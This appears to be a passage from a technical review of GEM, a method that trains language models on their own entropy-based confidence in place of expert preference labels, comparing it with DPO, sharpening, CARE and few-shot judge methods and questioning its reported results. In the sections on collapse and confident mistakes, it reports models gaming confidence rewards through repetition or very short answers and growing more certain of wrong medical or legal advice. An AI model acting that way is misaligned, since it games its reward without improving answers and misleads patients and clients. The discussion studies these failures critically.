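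*DPO's* update has a different form. When the doctor prefers A, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, gives its strength as

β · σ( r̂(B) − r̂(A) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward, which compares the policy with the reference model. This is always positive, so DPO always pushes towards the doctor's choice. It pushes hardest when the model has the pair the wrong way round.

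The table compares the two for a pair in which the doctor prefers A. It assumes the reference model gave both answers the same probability, so the gap between the answers is the same for both kinds of reward. It also leaves out DPO's constant factor β.

| Gap between the rewards of A and B | SEGA's push towards A | DPO's push towards A |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the model strongly favours B) | −1.5 | 0.95 |
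| −1 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 (the model strongly favours A) | 1.5 | 0.05 |

DPO and SEGA are not equivalent as written. In the first row, DPO corrects the model's mistake while SEGA makes it worse. In the last row, the model has already learned the pair, so DPO's update is close to zero, but SEGA's is at its largest. If the doctor had preferred B, DPO's updates would change direction and SEGA's would stay the same.

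The average of log π over a model's own answers is minus the entropy of its distribution over answers. When SEGA maximises this reward, it therefore minimises that entropy, and the model ends up giving nearly all its probability to one answer. The paper's guarantee that SEGA converges doesn't ensure that this answer is correct, because a model can also converge to always giving the same wrong answer.

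Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed a closely related procedure, which they call sharpening. Their reward is the log-probability of an answer under a fixed copy of the starting model, and they keep the KL penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_base(a)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A a 40% probability and B 60%. With β at 0.5, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 23% and 77%. A smaller β makes the split more extreme, but no value of β puts A ahead. If the doctor prefers A, sharpening makes the model worse on that question. As Huang and colleagues point out, sharpening can't add information to the model, a limit it shares with data expansion.

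Without a reference model, the reward also depends on answer length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 60%, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of about −26 and a 200-token answer about −102. A reward based on log π will tend to favour short answers, whereas S, with a fixed number of fork tokens, tends to favour long ones. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes much of the effect of length.

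SEGA still differs from DPO when S is the reward. The push towards A is then half the difference between S(A) and S(B), which still doesn't include the doctor's label. The push also doesn't fade as the model learns to favour A, unless S happens to change. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version of DPO without this fading could cause the language model to degenerate. One variant of SEGA uses only the sign of the advantage, so every above-average chain gets a push of the same size.

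One could build a version of SEGA that does reduce to DPO. It would use S to rank the chains and train with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings of more than two items, with rewards measured relative to a reference model. With two chains, this is ordinary DPO. But S would replace the doctor as the annotator, so the theory would guarantee only that the model learns to match S's rankings.

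DPO's theory therefore gives no reason to expect SEGA to learn doctors' preferences. GEM could still work well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from its experiments.

### Results on general preferences

For the general tests, Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference comparisons, then had each model choose the better of two answers to each question. They compared GEM with supervised training, DPO, a reward model with PPO, and two newer methods, PRO and IPO. PRO extends preference training to ranked lists, and IPO has the model judge its own answers before training with DPO. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the benchmark's.

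| Method | Average | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 74.6% |
| IPO | 68.6% | 67.3% | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| PRO | 66.8% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| DPO | 64.4% | 63.2% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Reward model with PPO | 60.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.2% |
| Supervised training | 58.6% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 58.1% |

GEM beat the next best method by at least 6.5 points on every benchmark, but the baselines were weak. In the GFRIEND paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the same Llama model without any preference training, and it averaged 64.8% on these benchmarks. If the two papers' tests are comparable, supervised training and PPO made the model worse, and DPO made no difference. GEM's improvement over the starting model would be about 11 points, smaller than its 17-point lead over the supervised baseline.

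The GEM paper cites GFRIEND but leaves it out of its tables, though GFRIEND would have been a more demanding comparison. GFRIEND also used 3,000 Skywork pairs and the same Llama model, and it averaged 75.0%, almost the same as GEM. GEM did better on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, while GFRIEND scored 80.4% on RewardBench, five points above GEM. The similar averages provide little evidence that ranking chains by entropy works better than checking judgements against labels.

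Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs. With 500 pairs, GEM reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for IPO and 55.5% for PPO. Across the range from 500 to 3,000 pairs, GEM averaged about 70% and IPO about 64%.

However, the untrained Llama model had already scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback, the benchmark that this test supposedly used. By that measure, training on 500 labels brought almost no improvement. The reported results may instead be averages over three benchmarks. At 3,000 pairs, GEM's reported score is 75.7%, which matches its three-benchmark average, not the 77.1% it scored on UltraFeedback. The figures for IPO and supervised training also match their three-benchmark averages. If the curves do show averages, the right comparison is the untrained model's average of 64.8%, and GEM with 500 pairs did slightly worse than that.

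The discussion of the main results raises similar doubts. The paper claims that GEM scores 7 to 10 points above the PPO baseline on UltraFeedback and RewardBench, but its table shows a lead of about 16 points on each. It also claims that GEM comes within 5% of GPT-4, but none of its tables includes a result for GPT-4 or any other external judge. The GFRIEND paper did test GPT-4o, which averaged 74.0% on the three benchmarks. GEM does well by comparison, leading on two of them and trailing by about five points on RewardBench.

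### Agreement with medical preferences

The medical test is the most relevant to learning from scarce expert labels. Zhao and colleagues took 3,500 pairs from the iCliniq website, trained on 3,000 and tested on 500.

| Method | Agreement with medical preferences |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | 65.3% |
| DPO | 70.1% |
| Reward model with PPO | 72.5% |
| GEM | 78.2% |

GEM leads PPO by 5.7 points, or about 28 of the 500 pairs. Given sampling error alone, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points, though comparing two methods on the same pairs usually gives a somewhat narrower range.

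The choice of when to stop training adds a bias in GEM's favour. If ten stopping points were equally good and their errors on the 500 pairs were independent, the best-scoring one would look about 2.8 points better than it is. Stopping points from the same run share many of their errors, so the actual bias is probably smaller. It would matter less for the comparison if the baselines had the same advantage, but it is unclear from the paper whether they did.

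The figures 65.3%, 70.1% and 72.5% also can't each come from a single pass over 500 pairs, because any count out of 500 gives a percentage with an even digit in the first decimal place. They could be averages over repeated runs, though the paper doesn't mention any. The text also swaps two of the table's results, giving 72% for DPO and 70% for PPO. A later passage about DPO agrees with the table, so the table is more likely to be right.

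A more serious problem is that readers can't tell whose preferences the test measures. Zhao and colleagues head the results column "Expert Agreement" but write that the pairs were annotated "via experts or heuristic signals". They don't define the heuristic or report what share of the annotations came from experts, how many experts there were, or how often they agreed.

What the 78.2% means depends heavily on where the labels came from. If every label came from one expert who is right 89% of the time, and GEM's errors are independent of the expert's, GEM picked the truly better answer in about 86% of pairs. If a rule of thumb produced most of the labels, the figure mainly measures how well GEM learned that rule.

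GFRIEND, an earlier method from Zhao and colleagues, scored 83% in its own medical test, which used the same number of iCliniq pairs, divided in the same way. If the pairs and labels are the same, GEM did worse than GFRIEND and slightly worse than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The GEM paper doesn't mention these results. The team may have relabelled the data, which would make the percentages incomparable.

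The comparison with an ordinary reward model is also incomplete. PPO uses a reward model to train a policy, and either could have been used to choose between the answers in the test. The 72.5% may therefore be the policy's accuracy, and the reward model's accuracy may be different.

The test of GEM has a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues had the trained model choose between two answers, so the 78.2% measures how well the model chooses after training, not how accurate S is. They could have tested the idea behind GEM directly by calculating S for both answers in each test pair and counting how often the preferred answer scored higher. This would need no new labels and very little computing time. They report such scores for only two pairs, the one about the vaccine and one about why the sky is blue. In the second pair, S was 0.72 for a step-by-step explanation of how light scatters and 0.31 for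 a two-sentence answer that explained almost nothing. All five judges agreed with S, but any reasonable measure, including length, would have picked the same answer.

The paper's abstract also names law as a field where expert labels are scarce, but there is no legal experiment.

### Mathematics, facts and conversation

Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained models' answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder competition problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (80 open-ended prompts). On MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's replies with those of the supervised baseline.

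| Method | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 40.1% | 5.8% | 32.4% | 35% |
| Reward model with PPO | 44.7% | 7.3% | 34.0% | 47% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 8.5% | 35.6% | 52% |
| GEM | 55.6% | 10.5% | 38.2% | 68% |

GEM came first on all four, but the mathematics scores are surprisingly low. Meta reports that its Llama model scores 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH without this training. GEM's model scores 24 points lower on GSM8K and about a third as high on MATH. The tests weren't identical, because Meta included a few worked examples in its prompts, but this seems unlikely to explain such large differences.

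Supervised training on preferred answers may have made the model worse at mathematics, and GEM may have only partly reversed this. Alternatively, the scoring may have missed many correct solutions. Zhao and colleagues read each answer from a special tag at the end, so a model that solved the problem but omitted the tag may have got no credit. GEM rewards chains that end in a confident final answer, so it may have trained the model to finish in the expected format more often. GEM could still be useful under either explanation, but the 15-point improvement on GSM8K isn't good evidence of better reasoning.

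The results on conversation are more encouraging, although they come from only 80 prompts, so the 68% win rate could plausibly reflect a true rate of 58% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues also report that GEM beat the PPO model 60% of the time, but if that comparison used the same 80 prompts, the two models could be equally good. GPT-4-Turbo may also have favoured GEM's replies for their length, since the baseline's were often too brief. Zhao and colleagues tracked length but published no figures for it. They say human evaluators mostly preferred GEM's answers, again without numbers, and they give no results for a toxicity test they describe among their experiments.

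### Which parts of GEM helped?

To see what each part contributed, Zhao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Version | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | Medical preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs only | 69.0% | 48.3% | 70.5% |
| SEGA, fork entropy only | 74.2% | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| SEGA, final entropy only | 73.8% | 52.7% | 75.0% |
| Both entropy terms, DPO instead of SEGA | 74.5% | 53.4% | 73.0% |
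| Both entropy terms and SEGA (full GEM) | 77.1% | 55.6% | 78.2% |

The full method did best in every column. Removing the reward for final confidence sometimes led the model to write a long chain without reaching an answer. Removing the reward for fork entropy made it commit too quickly and start making up answers. Both observations fit the reasoning behind S.

Using either entropy term alone produced about five of the eight points that GEM gained on UltraFeedback, even though one term rewards uncertainty and the other rewards certainty. This suggests that much of the improvement came from something the versions share, such as extra practice at writing out reasoning. The paper doesn't include a control that gives the five chains random scores and trains with SEGA as usual. If the model still improved by several points under that control, S would explain only part of the gain.

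The medical column doesn't show very clearly how much each part contributes, because each figure has a sampling error of nearly four points either way and the gaps between the full method and the partial versions are only 3.2 to 5.2 points. The first row is also hard to interpret. It uses only the human pairs, like the DPO baseline in the earlier tables, but its scores differ from that baseline by 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.9 on GSM8K. The paper doesn't identify the training method used for this row.

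### Could another team reproduce it?

Zhao and colleagues promised to release their code, but no public repository, independent replication or follow-up study had been found by early December 2026. Without the code, another team would have to guess many details. The paper gives the learning rate, batch size and number of chains, but not the value of λ or the number of fork tokens. It offers several ways to turn scores into rewards and several baselines to subtract. It also mentions using attention and a Bayesian ranking scheme similar to TrueSkill, a system for rating game players, but gives no formula for either.

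The choice of reward would matter most. S gives higher scores to chains in which the model is uncertain before reaching a confident answer, while β · log π gives higher scores to whatever the model was already likely to write. Two teams that followed different parts of the paper could therefore train quite different models, even though both could reasonably say they had implemented GEM.

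## Does a model's own confidence show which answer is right?

GEM's score, like any reward based on a model's own confidence, can teach the model something useful only if the model already gives good answers some probability, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never writes. The model must also be more confident in good answers than in bad ones on the questions at hand.

If the model gives good advice with probability p, at least one of five answers is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 83% when p is 30%, but only 23% when p is 5%. The rest of the time, GEM ranks five bad answers and reinforces at least one of them.

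He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens when the second condition fails. In one method they analyse, the model answers a question many times and the reward goes to whichever final answer is most common. If that answer has probability p, one full round of training with a KL penalty of weight β raises it to

p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

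With β = 1, an answer with 60% probability rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The favoured answer gains probability whether it is right or wrong, as in the sharpening that Huang et al. analysed. He et al. prove that the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start, as long as that answer stays the most common. They extend the analysis to rewards based on entropy and other measures of confidence.

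Sharpening can raise a model's accuracy without teaching it anything new. Suppose a model faces ten questions with two possible answers each. It picks the right answer 60% of the time on seven of them and 30% of the time on the other three, for an average accuracy of 51%. After complete sharpening, it always picks the answer it already favored, so it gets the seven right and the three wrong, and its accuracy rises to 70%.

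### Confidence as a reward in mathematics

The best evidence for self-scoring comes from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using only a reward for low average token entropy. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of math problems and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

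| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Correct answer format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

The entropy reward raised the average by 7.5 points. Random rewards raised it by 2.6, so about a third of the improvement doesn't depend on confidence.

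Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained each model on the questions they tested it on, though without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, which has separate training questions. There, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and only Mistral 7B gained much (49% compared with 39%). The evidence that the method helps with new questions is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

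Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence correlated with accuracy most strongly in the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and only weakly near the beginning. This supports the part of GEM's score that rewards a confident ending.

Picking the answer the model is most confident in doesn't always help. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of picking one of up to 64 responses a model wrote to each task. On τ²-Bench, where models must plan and use tools, picking the response with the highest confidence near its end did worse than picking at random for all five models in the main comparison. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 21% instead of 26%. Even on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this method lowered the score for three of the five models, although a single question changes that score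 by 3.3 points.

### High-entropy tokens and when they occur

GEM also rewards uncertainty at the forks in a chain of thought. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give good evidence in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that such forks exist. They measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.67, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two words. Many of the most uncertain tokens were words like "however", "because" and "suppose", which begin a new step or change its direction.

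Wang, Yu and colleagues then changed how randomly the model chose its words, and found that reducing randomness at the forks hurt accuracy much more than reducing it elsewhere. They also found that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of on every token, raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points on AIME 2025. Qwen3-14B gained about 5 points on each, and Qwen3-8B did about as well with either method. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse.

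However, the model in these experiments needed rewards based on known answers to learn which choices at forks were good. The results show that these choices matter, but not that a chain with more uncertain forks is more likely to be right.

The timing of the uncertainty may be more informative. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues marked the stretches of high entropy in each response and calculated their average position. Among 64 responses to one question, the average position was typically 47% of the way through correct responses and 55% of the way through wrong ones. Picking the response with the earliest uncertainty raised the AIME 2025 score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.5% to 90.0%, or about four more questions out of 30. This method also beat picking at random on the tool-use tasks for all five models.

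This fits GEM's idea of exploring first and then committing. But GEM's fork entropy averages over the most uncertain tokens wherever they occur, so a chain that lists three possible causes of a symptom at the start can get the same score as one whose uncertainty comes just before its conclusion.

### Collapse into repetition

A model can lower its average entropy without improving its answer. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.4. If the model then repeats its last sentence for another 300 tokens, each so predictable that its entropy is only 0.01, the average falls to about 0.11. A reward based on low entropy improves a great deal, even though the patient gets no new advice.

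In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimise entropy on mathematics problems. After a few updates, it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. The larger Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then steadily got worse.

The paper's own method, Intuitor, uses a different measure of confidence, self-certainty, which is high when the next-token probabilities are far from uniform. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% from training with known answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak in a run of two passes through the data. But at the paper's usual 128 questions per update, that run would have been only about 120 updates, which may be too short to show a later decline.

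He et al. ran longer tests of five rewards based on confidence or agreement, using Qwen3-1.7B and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell with every reward. It fell most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. Two entropy rewards led to repetition, and a reward for the answer's overall probability led to very short responses. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

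In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy begin to decline much sooner, generally after about 20 updates, and sometimes fall below its starting level. Most of the early improvement came from following instructions better rather than reasoning better. Words such as "but" and "because" also became rarer, which suggests that entropy minimisation removes some of the useful forks.

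They found little benefit for models that had already been through instruction tuning, which matters for GEM because it starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prabhudesai and colleagues did see gains with such models, but mostly on the questions used for training. GEM has some protection against repetition because it rewards entropy at forks as well as confidence at the end, but it has no KL penalty. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues removed this penalty from Intuitor, accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, but accuracy on a programming test fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, below the untrained model's 9.3%. A hospital that checked only medical accuracy could miss a drop like this.

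The reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, so a team needs labelled questions to know when to stop training. He et al. found that training on a small set of questions avoids collapse, which is encouraging for a clinic with little data, but a model that avoids collapse can still become more certain of its mistakes.

### Confident mistakes

He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its preferred answer without any change in whether that answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

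Training on six problems that the model mostly got wrong still led it to solve two others. The two test problems were the ones that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The result would be more convincing evidence that sharpening can help on problems outside the training set if the test problems had been chosen at random.

In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at confident mistakes. They took right and wrong responses to 20 mathematics problems per model and found 32-token stretches with high or low entropy. They then restarted the response 64 times from just before each stretch. The table shows how often the new responses reached the right answer.

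| Original response | Restarted before | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A confident stretch | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Right | An uncertain stretch | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| Wrong | A confident stretch | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Wrong | An uncertain stretch | 16.3% | 15.9% |

In this experiment, when entropy was low, the model was likely to get the same result again, whether right or wrong. Generating more responses is therefore a poor way to find a confident mistake, because most of them will repeat it.

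Yeo and colleagues used this finding to weight rewards and penalties by token entropy. Their method puts most of the reward for a right response on uncertain tokens, so that the model learns to repeat a lucky success, and most of the penalty for a wrong response on confident tokens. Qwen3-4B's base model reached 20.2% on AIME 2024 with this method and 12.5% with ordinary training. Both methods require knowing which responses are right.

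So does the method that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ERR+*. They noticed that entropy drops more often and more sharply in correct responses, as if the model were settling one question after another. In the first phase of training, they add up these drops and divide by the logarithm of the response's length (plus one). A correct response earns

1.0 + 0.3 × drop score, up to a maximum of 1.5

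A wrong response gets a reward of 0.1, however large its drops are. If the drops in a 200-token response add up to 4, the drop score is about 0.75, and the reward is 1.23 if the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to correct answers because the model could otherwise earn it with reasoning that looks well structured but is factually wrong. GEM doesn't have this restriction because an expert would have to check the answers.

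### Calibration in medicine and the danger of old advice

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In medicine, researchers have mostly studied calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

Self-scoring has to rank several answers to the same question, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that it can. A model that is right 83% of the time and assigns 83% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate good answers from bad. A model that is always 20 points too confident could still rank its answers perfectly. Calibration studies are therefore only indirect evidence of whether self-scoring works, though they do show whether confidence falls when answers are less likely to be right.

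*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% of them correctly, and its reported confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. Only GPT-5 was reasonably well calibrated. The other four models included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which GEM builds on.

They also replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. The test is slightly unfair, because the question still contains all the original information and a doctor might want to answer "none of these". Still, if a model's confidence stays high when every remaining medical option is wrong, that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

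*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that all the general-purpose models it tested were overconfident and that larger models were no better. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider for open-ended questions, the kind patients usually ask, than for questions with a fixed set of answers.

The most dangerous errors for self-scoring are answers that used to be correct, or that are correct somewhere else. For many years, doctors commonly suggested that healthy older people take low-dose aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. Since 2022, US guidance has advised against starting it for this purpose at 60 or older. A model may have read far more pages with the old advice than with the new.

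Suppose a model gives the same outdated advice 95% of the time. If it answers a question five times, all five answers will be wrong in 77% of cases. They will agree and may all end confidently, so neither entropy nor a majority vote will reveal the problem. Another model may not help if it learned from the same web pages.

The same problem arises in law, where rules differ by jurisdiction. People generally have two years to sue over a personal injury in California but one in Tennessee. If a client in Tennessee asks about the deadline and the model was trained mostly on text about California, it may give two years as the answer with high confidence. More reasoning wouldn't correct this error, because every step may be valid under California law.

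Adding the date and jurisdiction to the question may help if the model has learned the right rule but didn't apply it. Giving it the current guideline or statute is safer, because getting the right answer no longer depends on what was most common in its training data. Training the model on its own confidence without such help will tend to make the old or foreign rule harder to correct.

### Being correct and being preferred

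Experts' preferences also depend on more than correctness. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that an open-ended task can have several valid answers whose quality depends on context and on what people want. Two replies to the patient on warfarin may both advise against ibuprofen, but a doctor may prefer the one that is calmer or explains which symptoms need urgent care.

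A mathematics solution usually ends with its answer, so confidence in the last tokens is confidence in that answer. A reply to a patient might begin with "No, don't take ibuprofen" and end with "I hope your knee feels better soon". Low entropy at the end of that reply reflects only the model's confidence in the closing courtesy, rather than in the medical advice.

GEM could avoid this by requiring a one-line conclusion, but that line wouldn't capture everything the doctor cares about, such as caution and tone, which are spread over the whole reply. Completeness is even harder to capture because it depends partly on what the reply leaves out. If the model never mentions the signs of internal bleeding, no token's entropy could show that the warning is missing.

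Even when a model compares two answers and gives its judgement in a final token, "A" or "B", high confidence isn't always desirable. On the statin question that splits cardiologists evenly, a good judge gives each answer about 50%, but rewarding confidence would favour a judge that gives one of them 95%.

### Buying labels where the model is misleading itself

A few labels can help by correcting a model's self-scoring where it is wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed CARE, a method that chooses which answers to obtain during training. For each mathematics problem, the model writes several responses, and the most common answer serves as a provisional label. CARE then uses two small classifiers.

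The first classifier estimates whether the provisional label is right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and how the answers are distributed. CARE keeps the most reliable provisional labels and gives them less weight when the classifier is less sure. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the update. CARE gets true labels for the problems with the largest expected change and drops the rest. These labels also help train the classifiers.

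Wang, Lu and colleagues measure this change as the distance between two lists of advantages, one calculated with the true label and one with the provisional label. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer. If the other three are all right, the distance is 5.7, the largest possible, because the true label reverses the sign of every advantage. If those three are wrong too, the distance is 2.8, because the true label stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer but there is no correct response to reinforce instead. If the most common answer was right, the distance is zero and the true label would be wasted.

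A label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes produces the right answer but usually ranks a wrong one higher. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| True labels used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| None, majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
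| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 88% of the gap between using no labels and using all of them for the largest model, and 55% for the 4B model. Adding the same number of random labels was no better than adding none, because the wrong provisional labels on the other problems still dominated training.

CARE even outperformed a version that used the true distances, which can't be known in advance, to choose which examples experts should label. That version kept all of the model's remaining provisional labels, whereas CARE dropped the doubtful ones. Dropping them was apparently as important as choosing the right examples for experts to label.

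A clinic couldn't use CARE as it stands. It needs labels for 20 percent of about 17,000 problems, or about 3,400 labels, which would cost about $85,000 at $25 each. Each label must be a correct answer, not just a choice between two replies. Majority voting also needs short answers that a computer can match, while two good replies to a patient may have almost no sentences in common.

When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the model on only the randomly chosen true labels, it did better than when they also used the provisional ones. A team with a few hundred expert labels should run the same comparison before adding thousands of self-scored answers.

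## Can a handful of labels steer a model that already knows how to judge?

Five to a hundred labels are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, but they may be enough to adjust a model that can already judge. A general-purpose language model has been trained on a great deal of text about subjects such as warfarin and filing deadlines, and it can compare two answers without any training on experts' choices. It then only has to learn from the labels which standard to apply. At $25 each, 70 labels cost $1,750.

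### Labelled examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste a few labelled pairs into the judge's prompt, above the pair it has to judge. The table shows how often different judges picked the better answer on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, with and without such examples. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports the first two rows, and *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the others.

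| Judge | Number of examples | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8 | 57.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 92.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 94.6% | 94.8% |

Examples clearly helped only one of the six judges. They made three worse, and LLaVA ended up no better than chance. One likely reason is that each example contains a question and two full answers, so eight of them make the prompt many times longer. The examples may also have little to do with the new question, or contain an accidental pattern, such as "A" being right in four out of five cases. A label also shows only which answer the doctor chose, so the judge has to guess why.

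The choice of examples matters a lot. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies Indian languages in which reward models have seen little text. When a question about hotwiring cars was translated into Bodo, a reward model scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64). RELIC trains a search model to find examples, mostly from better-resourced languages such as Hindi, that bring out the difference between good and bad answers. In Santali, this raised one reward model's accuracy by 24% over using no examples, and by 21% over choosing examples for their similarity to the question. Nearly all the benefit came from better selection. But RELIC selects from large banks of labelled examples, and a clinic with 30 labels has few to choose from.

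### Steering a model's activations

In July 2025, researchers from Berkeley and other institutions introduced Activation Reward Models, which use the examples without putting them in the prompt for each new case. The method works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the current one. A model has hundreds of them, and each outputs a list of numbers called its activations.

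1. The model reads each labelled example, followed by a question such as "Which response better meets the criteria?" The method records every head's activations at the last token.
2. It averages each head's activations over all the examples.
3. A search finds the heads that are worth changing. Each head starts with some probability of being included, and over 600 rounds the search raises the probabilities of heads whose averages help the model reproduce the labels.
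4. For a new answer, the method replaces the activations of the chosen heads with their averages and asks whether the answer meets the criteria. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes".

Averaging removes the details of individual cases. Suppose one head outputs (2, 5) for an example about warfarin, (2, −1) for one about statins and (2, −4) for one about insulin. The average is (2, 0). The second number depended on the drug and cancels out, leaving the first, which is the same in all three examples. Ideally, that number represents the standard the doctor applied each time.

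With up to 130 examples per topic, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on RewardBench to 77.2%, compared with 72.0% without examples and 74.6% with eight in the prompt. Light fine-tuning on 130 examples reached 73.6%. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 68.8%, although putting examples in the prompt had lowered it.

RewardBench has four topics, so 130 examples per topic comes to 520 labels, worth $13,000. Most of them were unnecessary, since 12 per topic gave 76.1% and 40 gave 76.0%.

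A stronger model would have helped far more than steering did. GPT-4o scored 87.6% in the same tests. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, which is slightly newer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about the same size, scored 92.9% without examples when they let it reason first and took the majority of five judgements. It therefore makes sense to try a stronger model before steering a weak one.

The researchers argue that steering works best for narrow, well-defined standards such as safety, because a few examples can't represent a subject as broad as mathematics. The Qwen results fit this poorly, since accuracy rose by 8.2 points on reasoning but only 2.1 on safety. It fell slightly on the hardest chat questions.

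Steering did have a large effect on length bias. The judge had to choose between a short, accurate summary and a long, tedious one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the short one 1.4% of the time before steering and 78.4% of the time after steering with 80 examples. GPT-4o, without steering, picked it 3.9% of the time. However, the short summary was always better, so a judge that simply preferred short answers would have got nearly every pair right. A fairer test would include pairs in which the better answer is longer, as a reply to a patient sometimes has to be.

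The method requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with models that companies offer only over the internet. It suits a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers.

### Turning labels into written criteria

Xie and colleagues turn the labels into a written list of criteria, or rubric, that a judge reads before comparing answers. Their method, first published as Auto-Rubric in October 2025, doesn't change any weights. For each labelled pair, a language model proposes criteria that might explain the choice. A judge then compares the two answers using those criteria. If the judge picks the answer the annotator preferred, the criteria go into a pool; otherwise, the model revises them and tries again, up to ten times.

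Suppose a client in Tennessee asks how long they have to sue after being hurt in a car accident. Answer A says one year and suggests calling a lawyer soon. Answer B says two years and adds a useful list of evidence to keep. A lawyer picks A because the deadline is one year.

The model might first propose the criterion "The answer should be thorough and practical." A judge using it picks B, so the criterion fails the check. The model then proposes "The answer should give the deadline that applies in the client's state." A judge with knowledge of Tennessee law now picks A, so this criterion goes into the pool. It will also work for clients in other states.

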